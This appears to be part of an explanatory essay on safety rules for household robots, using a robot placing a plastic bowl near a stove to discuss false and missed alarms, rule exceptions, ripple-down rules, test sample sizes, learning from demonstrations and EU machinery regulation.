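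Engineers could still use the crude rule about plastic and heat to trigger a check by the model. When the rule applies, the robot holds on to the bowl while the model checks whether the stove is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model clears 90 per cent of the cold stoves and wrongly clears 2 per cent of the hot ones. Of the 857 false alarms, 86 remain, and the robot still catches 44 of the 45 hazards that the simple rule caught. The rule with a heat sensor caught 41, with 43 false alarms. If the model wrongly cleared 20 per cent of the hot stoves, the robot would catch only 36 hazards, and the sensor would be better at both catching hazards and avoiding false alarms. Engineers would therefore have to measure how often the model wrongly clears hot stoves, using pictures of their own robot's stoves, before they let it cancel an alarm.

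## Testing a rule and correcting one that is too general

Any fixed rule will produce mistakes in use, whether it can veto an action or only triggers a check by a model. Ertle therefore expected engineers to refine his general rules. But a robot that refuses to put down a bowl looks the same whatever the cause, and a correction that suits one cause may be dangerous for another, so engineers have to find the cause before they change the rule.

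### Finding the cause of an error

To find the cause, engineers need a record of the situation. It should include the objects the robot recognised, its confidence in each, their attributes and distances, the conditions that became true, and the risk values. Each cause leaves a different trace:

| Error | Cause | What happens at the stove |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Condition too general | The robot refuses to put a silicone mould into the oven, although every entry in the record is correct |
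| False alarm | Distance too wide | The robot rejects a place 45 cm from the plate where a bowl would stay cool, and similar alarms cluster near the limit |
| False alarm | Wrong label | The robot always rejects one particular steel bowl, because the database lists it as plastic |
| False alarm | Recognition error | The robot takes a steel bowl for a plastic one, but only in poor light |
| False alarm | Worst-case assumption | The robot avoids a cold stove, and the record contains no temperature |
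| Missed alarm | Unlisted hazard | The robot carries water towards a pan of burning oil, and no condition becomes true |
| Missed alarm | Missing label | The rule works for the salad bowl but not for a new plastic jug |
| Missed alarm | Distance too narrow | The condition becomes true but the risk value is zero, and the jug softens 18 cm from the plate |
| Missed alarm | Exception too wide | An exception for silicone cancels the alarm, and a silicone mat burns on the hob |

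Recognition errors can also cause missed alarms. If the record doesn't show whether a recognition error or the rule is at fault, engineers can change one entry at a time and run the rules again. If correcting the label removes a false alarm, the label caused it, but if the alarm remains when every entry is correct, the rule is at fault.

A condition that is too general is easy to confuse with a worst-case assumption, because the rule works as its engineers intended in both cases. With the silicone mould, the robot lacks a fact about the material, which an engineer can enter once, whereas with the cold stove it doesn't know whether the stove is hot at that moment, which only a sensor or a person can tell it.

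Missed alarms are harder to diagnose because nothing triggers the robot to record the situation. It could save a recording of the last minute whenever somebody grabs an object out of its gripper or presses the emergency button. Ertle suggests treating a press of the emergency button as a signal that a learning robot has done something bad, and engineers could use the same signal to choose which recordings to examine. This method would still miss any hazard that nobody noticed.

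### Repairs and their side effects

Suppose the owner complains about the silicone mould. If the engineers split the attribute "plastic" by heat resistance, they have to decide how much heat a plastic must withstand to count as resistant. Silicone moulds typically withstand a little over 200 °C, which is enough for most baking, but a ceramic hob can reach almost 600 °C. Exempting all heat-resistant plastics from the rule would correct a false alarm at the oven but create a missed alarm at the hob. The engineers would need an attribute such as "withstands 200 °C" and a matching one for each heat source. An object should stay in the more dangerous class until somebody has reclassified it.

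A narrower repair is to add an exception for silicone moulds in ovens. In the notation of the general rule, the condition changes from a ∧ b to

a ∧ b ∧ ¬c,

where ¬ means "not" and *c* stands for "the object is a silicone mould and the heat source is an oven". Like any requirement joined by "and", the exception can only cancel alarms, and it gives the recogniser a new way to cause a missed alarm. If the engineers exempted moulds near any heat source, and the recogniser took 2 per cent of plastic bowls for moulds, the simple rule in the earlier example would detect 88.4 per cent of hazards instead of 90.25. Limiting the exception to ovens prevents most of this loss, because the robot would have to mistake the hob for an oven as well.

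Adding a sensed condition, such as a temperature reading, has the same drawback, as the earlier comparison of the simple rule and the heat sensor showed. But both repairs leave the rule unchanged for most objects, whereas changing the distance affects all of them.

Changing the distance at which the risk value reaches zero can also change the value at places where nobody had reported a problem. With the straight line from the 2010 paper, which reaches zero at 50 centimetres, the risk value at 10 centimetres is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. If engineers move the zero point to 15 centimetres to stop the alarms at 45, the value at 10 centimetres drops to 1 − 10/15 = 0.33. A robot that accepts risk values up to 0.4 would now put the bowl there. To remove only the distant alarms, the engineers would have to keep the old values near the plate and lower the values further out.

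The robot could also ask a person. Ertle mentions this only as future work, suggesting that an unknown object, which should count as an unpredictable risk, might trigger a conversation in which the robot extends its knowledge. For the stove, it would be better to ask about a fact ("Is the plate cold?") than for permission ("May I put this here?"), because a busy owner may grant permission without looking. Even a correct answer may become wrong an hour later, so the robot should use it for a single placement and not store it as a permanent exception.

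### Why engineers can't list every exception

After an exception is added for silicone moulds, somebody will complain about a toy stove, a showroom kitchen without electricity, or a hob with a heatproof cover. Some exceptions have their own exceptions. A stove that is turned off is safe unless somebody has just used it, and a cover protects the bowl unless it has slipped.

In the 1970s John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described this as the qualification problem. One of his examples was using a boat to cross a river. The boat needs oars, the oars must fit, the boat mustn't leak, and anybody who tries to complete the list can think of another condition. McCarthy's remedy, called circumscription, was to let a program assume that nothing is abnormal unless its information implies otherwise. A rule about plastic and heat in this style would be

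plastic ∧ heat ∧ ¬abnormal → risk,

where "abnormal" covers every exception that engineers have written down so far. They can add new exceptions without rewriting the rule.

The effect of an incomplete list depends on what the robot assumes by default. In McCarthy's example, the default is that the boat works, so an unlisted problem can drown somebody. In the rule about plastic and heat, the default is danger, so an unlisted exception causes only a false alarm. But for Ertle's rules as a set, the default is safety. If no condition becomes true, the total risk is zero, so an unlisted hazard causes a missed alarm. An incomplete list of exceptions is therefore much safer than an incomplete list of rules, which is a reason for engineers to work on the hazard matrix before exceptions such as toy stoves.

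The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer made a related point about rules for people in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A restaurant might ban dogs to protect its guests from disturbance. The ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out quiet guide dogs, and under-inclusive because it lets in noisy people. "Plastic near a strong heat source" has both faults too, since it includes the silicone mould in the oven and leaves out the wooden cutting board on the hob. Adding exceptions reduces only the first fault, because exceptions to a rule about plastic cannot make it cover wood.

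Schauer also argues that if a waiter may ignore the ban whenever a dog seems harmless, the waiter is judging disturbance case by case. That may give better results if the waiter has good judgement. A fixed rule is more attractive if the waiter is unreliable or has no time to think, or if guests need to know in advance what to expect. The same applies to a robot that may overrule its safety principles when it sees no real danger, because its makers then have to trust its judgement in those cases. However, robot makers can have every robot obey the rule strictly today and send them all a corrected rule next month, which would be awkward for the restaurant.

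### Adding exceptions without disturbing old cases

Frequent corrections cause a practical problem, because changing a rule to fix one case can make it give the wrong answer in another. Paul Compton and his colleagues ran into this problem in the 1980s at the Garvan Institute in Sydney, while maintaining a program that interpreted thyroid tests. They noticed that experts usually explained why one conclusion was better than another for a particular patient, and seldom explained how they reached that conclusion in general. Compton and Bob Jansen based a method called ripple-down rules on this observation.

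Under this method, nobody edits an existing rule. When a rule gives a wrong answer, the expert attaches an exception to that rule, and the program considers the exception only when the rule applies. The program also stores the case that led to each rule. The expert has to choose a condition that is true of the new case and false of the stored one, so that the old case keeps its answer. For the stove, the result after two corrections might be:

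- Plastic near a strong heat source: **risk**. Stored case: a salad bowl on the hob.
  - Except a silicone mould going into an oven: **no risk**. Stored case: a mould full of cake mixture.
    - Except when the oven's grill is on: **risk**. Stored case: a mould directly under the grill.

To write the last line, an engineer only had to compare two moulds and name the difference between them. Adding it couldn't change the rules about water and electricity, because the program reaches the new line only through the two above it. This is an advantage over the automatic amendments to robot constitutions, which rewrite the rule itself and have sometimes made the results worse.

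The check protects only the stored cases, though. If the engineer had written the first exception as "except silicone", it would have passed, because the mould is silicone and the salad bowl is not, but it would also have exempted a silicone mat on a glowing hob. Engineers should test each new exception to a safety rule against all recorded hazardous situations, not just the one stored with the rule above it.

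Engineers may also have to repeat an exception. If toxic vapour and fire have separate rules, each rule needs its own exception for the mould, and an engineer may forget one. The original version of ripple-down rules gives one answer per case, while several of Ertle's rules can apply at once and return numbers. Later versions allow several conclusions, but engineers would still have to decide whether an exception sets the risk to zero or only lowers it.

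### Why repeated corrections may loosen a rule

In the earlier example of 1,000 placements a year, the simple rule raised 857 false alarms and missed 5 hazards. If those hazards led to toxic vapour as often as Ertle estimates, the household would notice one or two accidents a year. The manufacturer would receive hundreds of complaints about false alarms for every report of an accident.

Each complaint would also be justified. The engineer who examines it finds a harmless situation, adds an exception, and confirms that the alarm has stopped. If the exception also cancels a true alarm in one kitchen out of fifty, the engineer can't tell that from the complaint. After a hundred such corrections, the rule might be much weaker, even though each one looked reasonable.

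This is an argument, and manufacturers could behave differently. One fire reported in the press may lead to a larger correction than a thousand complaints, so a rule might loosen for years and then suddenly become very strict. Fear of lawsuits could also keep a manufacturer from loosening a rule at all.

Some accidents fit the argument. In 1997, a Korean Air jet hit a hill on its approach to Guam and 228 people died. The radar at Guam had a program that warned controllers about aircraft flying too low. Because it gave too many needless warnings, the US aviation authority had disabled it in all but the outermost mile of its 55-mile range. Investigators found that, had it not been disabled, the program would have given a warning about a minute before the crash. The braking delay in the Uber crash is a weaker example, because it made little difference to the outcome.

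These cases came to light because people died, so they can't show how often engineers loosen a rule without harm. A manufacturer could measure its engineers' tendency to loosen rules by recording whether each change adds or cancels alarms. If nearly all changes cancel alarms, the engineers should test the rule again on real hazards, even if no accident has happened.

### How many tests a rule needs

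Testing for missed alarms means creating the hazard under controlled conditions many times and counting how often the rule fails to report it. Let *p* be the true share of hazards that the rule misses. If the trials are independent, the probability of no misses in *n* trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

A rule that misses 1 per cent of hazards would pass 300 trials without a miss with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or slightly less than one time in twenty. After 300 trials without a miss, engineers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the rule misses no more than about 1 per cent of hazards. For n trials without a miss, this limit is approximately 3/n, so 30 trials show only that the rule misses less than about 10 per cent, and a limit of 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 trials.

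The whole chain has to pass, including recognition and labels. The simple rule in the running example misses 9.75 per cent of hazards, so it would probably fail about 29 times in 300 trials. Storing the stove's position on a map would reduce this to about 15. If there is one miss, engineers need 473 trials in total to support the same 1 per cent limit. If they repair the rule after a miss, they need to test it on new trials rather than the same 300, because they have fitted the repaired rule to those.

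A limit of 1 per cent on missed hazards may not be strict enough. A robot that encounters 50 hot stoves a year would, at this limit, miss one every two years, and a fleet of 10,000 such robots would miss 5,000 a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after a miss and on how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm.

Independence between trials is the hardest requirement to meet. Three hundred trials with the same bowl on the same hob are little better than one if the recogniser always identifies that bowl. If every test kitchen has a black ceramic hob, a rule that always fails on white hobs will pass. Engineers should vary the bowls, hobs, light and clutter roughly as they vary in real homes. Even then, the result applies only to the hazard they tested, so trials with plastic and heat would not reveal that the robot lacks a rule about water and burning oil.

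Running 300 new physical trials for every exception would be very expensive. If engineers saved the sensor data from the original trials, they can run a corrected rule on the recordings in minutes. But an exception changes the result only in trials where its condition is true. For the silicone mould, these are hazardous trials with moulds or with bowls that look like moulds, and the original series may have contained none. The engineers would learn more from a few new trials of this kind than from another 300 with salad bowls. They can't rely on the recordings if the correction also changes how the robot moves, because its sensors would then have recorded the scene from different angles.

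### Learning a rule from demonstrations

In Ertle's experiments with ironing and stacking, a person demonstrated what is dangerous and a program worked out the rule's condition. The method adds a demonstration to the usual safety process. Engineers first decide which hazards somebody has to demonstrate and which measurements the program needs. After a person demonstrates the hazards, the engineers examine and correct the learned rule before putting it into the robot. The demonstrator has to approach each hazard from every side without causing an accident. If nobody shows the program what happens on the left of a stove, for example, it has no basis for setting a limit there.

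In the first task, a person ironed while wearing a head-mounted camera, which imitated a robot's changing viewpoint. Printed markers let the program measure the relative position, angle and speed of the iron and the board. The danger was leaving the iron flat on the board for too long. Whenever it lay still there, the person held down a key to label the situation as risky. An iron in its holder or standing upright counted as safe. In the second task, the person stacked two objects. Laying the narrow one flat on the other was safe, but standing it upright was risky because it could topple.

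For each task, Ertle recorded three demonstrations for training, each lasting about two minutes, and a fourth for testing. He compared two kinds of neural network with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. The following counts for the decision tree are calculated from the rounded scores he reports, so they are approximate:

| Training demonstrations | Ironing: missed, out of 200 risky moments | Ironing: false alarms, out of 900 safe moments | Stacking: missed, out of 106 risky moments | Stacking: false alarms, out of 666 safe moments |
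|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 106 | 38 | 78 |
| 2 | 28 | 87 | 27 | 26 |
| 3 | 30 | 55 | 41 | 26 |

After three demonstrations, the tree missed 15 per cent of the risky moments, which is high for a hazard that can start a fire, although Ertle considers the tree's performance good. In the ironing task, each demonstration reduced the false alarms but slightly increased the misses. In the stacking task, the third demonstration increased the misses by half. When Ertle included the test recording in the training, the ironing tree missed only about 20 moments, but this mostly shows how well the tree fits situations it has already seen.

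Some of the misses may come from errors in the labels. In the training data for ironing, 112 of the 724 moments labelled as risky fell in the branch for an iron moving fast enough to be safe, perhaps because the person pressed or released the key too late. Such errors matter less in practice, because the robot would still detect the standstill a moment later. The 200 risky moments in the test also come from one recording and follow each other closely, so they amount to far fewer than 200 independent trials.

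The tree's main advantage is that engineers can examine it. It classifies the iron as safe when the iron is moving, in its holder, upright or lifted above the board. Another branch uses an angle that Ertle calls a fragment, which an engineer could investigate and remove. The tree's inputs don't include time or temperature, so it can learn that the iron is standing still, but not that it has stood still for too long or that it is cold. The learned rule is over-general in much the same way as the hand-written rule about the stove. Engineers who read the rule can see that it needs a timer, which they might never discover from the scores.

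The learning program's settings can also hide a rare hazard. For the ironing task, Ertle required every final branch of the tree to contain at least 100 moments, or about ten seconds of demonstration. This keeps the tree short and readable, but a danger demonstrated for only five seconds could never have its own branch.

### Manufacturer updates and learning in use

A robot can receive corrections in an update from the manufacturer or learn them at home. Learning at home is faster and can fit the rule to one kitchen, but it brings back the problem of learning from accidents. Ertle simulated this with a program that had to find a path past a cliff. The program lost 1 point per step and 500 for falling, and the cliff grew twice without warning. Every learning method he tested fell several times before it found a safe path. Most methods then soon stopped falling if their settings were well chosen,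 but some kept falling with badly chosen settings.

He compared the methods with a program that moved at random, and many did much better. He concludes from this that learning could help a robot facing an unfamiliar danger for which it has no safe response, provided that it receives some signal that the situation is bad. This seems right for a robot that would otherwise repeat a harmful action.

Ertle warns that untrained users may not foresee the consequences of what they teach a robot, and that nobody knows their intentions. An owner tired of alarms could demonstrate a hundred times that plastic beside the stove is "safe", always with the stove off. Where an accident could be severe, Ertle would limit learning from demonstration to the design phase. Ertle would consider it while the robot is in use only for tasks with minor consequences.

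An update is slower, but the manufacturer can test it first and compare reports from many homes. If a hot stove creates a hazardous situation 50 times a year in each home, 300 of these situations would take six years to occur in one home but about three weeks across 100 homes. However, an update with an exception that is too wide spreads the mistake to every robot at once. The manufacturer could limit the damage by sending the update to a few homes first, although missed alarms might not show up there for months.

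Ertle prefers a combination in which robots collect gaps and contradictions in their rules and report them to a central office, which examines the reports and arranges updates. He expects the rules to approach completeness over time. But robots can report only what they notice, such as a task they couldn't finish or an object they didn't recognise, so they would report false alarms far more often than missed alarms. The central office would have to look for missed alarms itself, using accident reports and new tests.

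A reasonable compromise is to let the robot tighten its rules at home but not loosen them. It could learn from its owner that a particular table wobbles and avoid it from then on. A request to ignore the stove would go to the manufacturer. Tightening needs limits too, because a robot with no permitted place to put a hot pan is also a hazard.

### What an assessor would ask for

A similar restriction will apply in the European Union from 20 January 2027 under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules, by the machine or its operator, that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes made while the machine is learning. An owner who teaches the robot to ignore the stove would be making such a change, and the manufacturer must design the control system to prevent it.

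However, the Machinery Regulation may not cover a robot for private homes. It excludes household appliances for domestic use if the EU laws on low-voltage or radio equipment apply to them, and a kitchen robot might count as such an appliance. The regulation much more clearly covers a robot waiter in a café. The manufacturer has to settle whether the regulation applies before preparing any documents.

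If the regulation applies, the assessor would expect a risk assessment that identifies the hazards, estimates their severity and probability, and takes foreseeable misuse into account. Ertle's hazard matrix and worksheet would provide much of this. For a robot that learns, the assessment must also include hazards that the manufacturer can foresee arising from the learning. Another provision requires that the machine not drop anything it is holding, so the assessor would want to know what happens to the bowl when a rule interrupts the movement.

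The regulation also requires records of later corrections. The machine must keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. If it operates with some autonomy and its behaviour can evolve by itself, it must also keep data on its safety-related decisions for one year. Authorities may use these records only to check conformity. The records don't have to include the reason for each change, but an engineer defending an exception three years later would need the case that led to it and the results of the hazardous trials.

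The kind of rule determines who carries out the assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an official summary, explains that an outside body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A hand-written safety principle doesn't evolve by itself, and arguably neither does a decision tree that engineers trained on demonstrations, corrected and then locked before sale, though a manufacturer would be wise to confirm this with the assessor. A tree that keeps learning in the kitchen would almost certainly need the outside assessment.

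The relevant standard for service robots is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition covers personal care robots. Its planned replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial service robots. The final draft was registered in July 2025, according to iTeh Standards, but the new edition was still unpublished in June 2026. A manufacturer should check which edition is in force before starting the assessment. According to Ertle, an early proposal for the standard required a list of the robot's tasks, with requirements for each. Such a list would help an assessor find rules that are too general, by checking that the robot can still do tasks such as bringing the dishes to the sink with all its rules active.

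The requirements for AI in machinery are also changing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, amends both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that machinery makers should no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. Instead, the European Commission is to add the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to the Machinery Regulation. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, an unofficial guide, these additions should apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer that launches a learning robot in 2027 can therefore expect to revise its documents in 2028.
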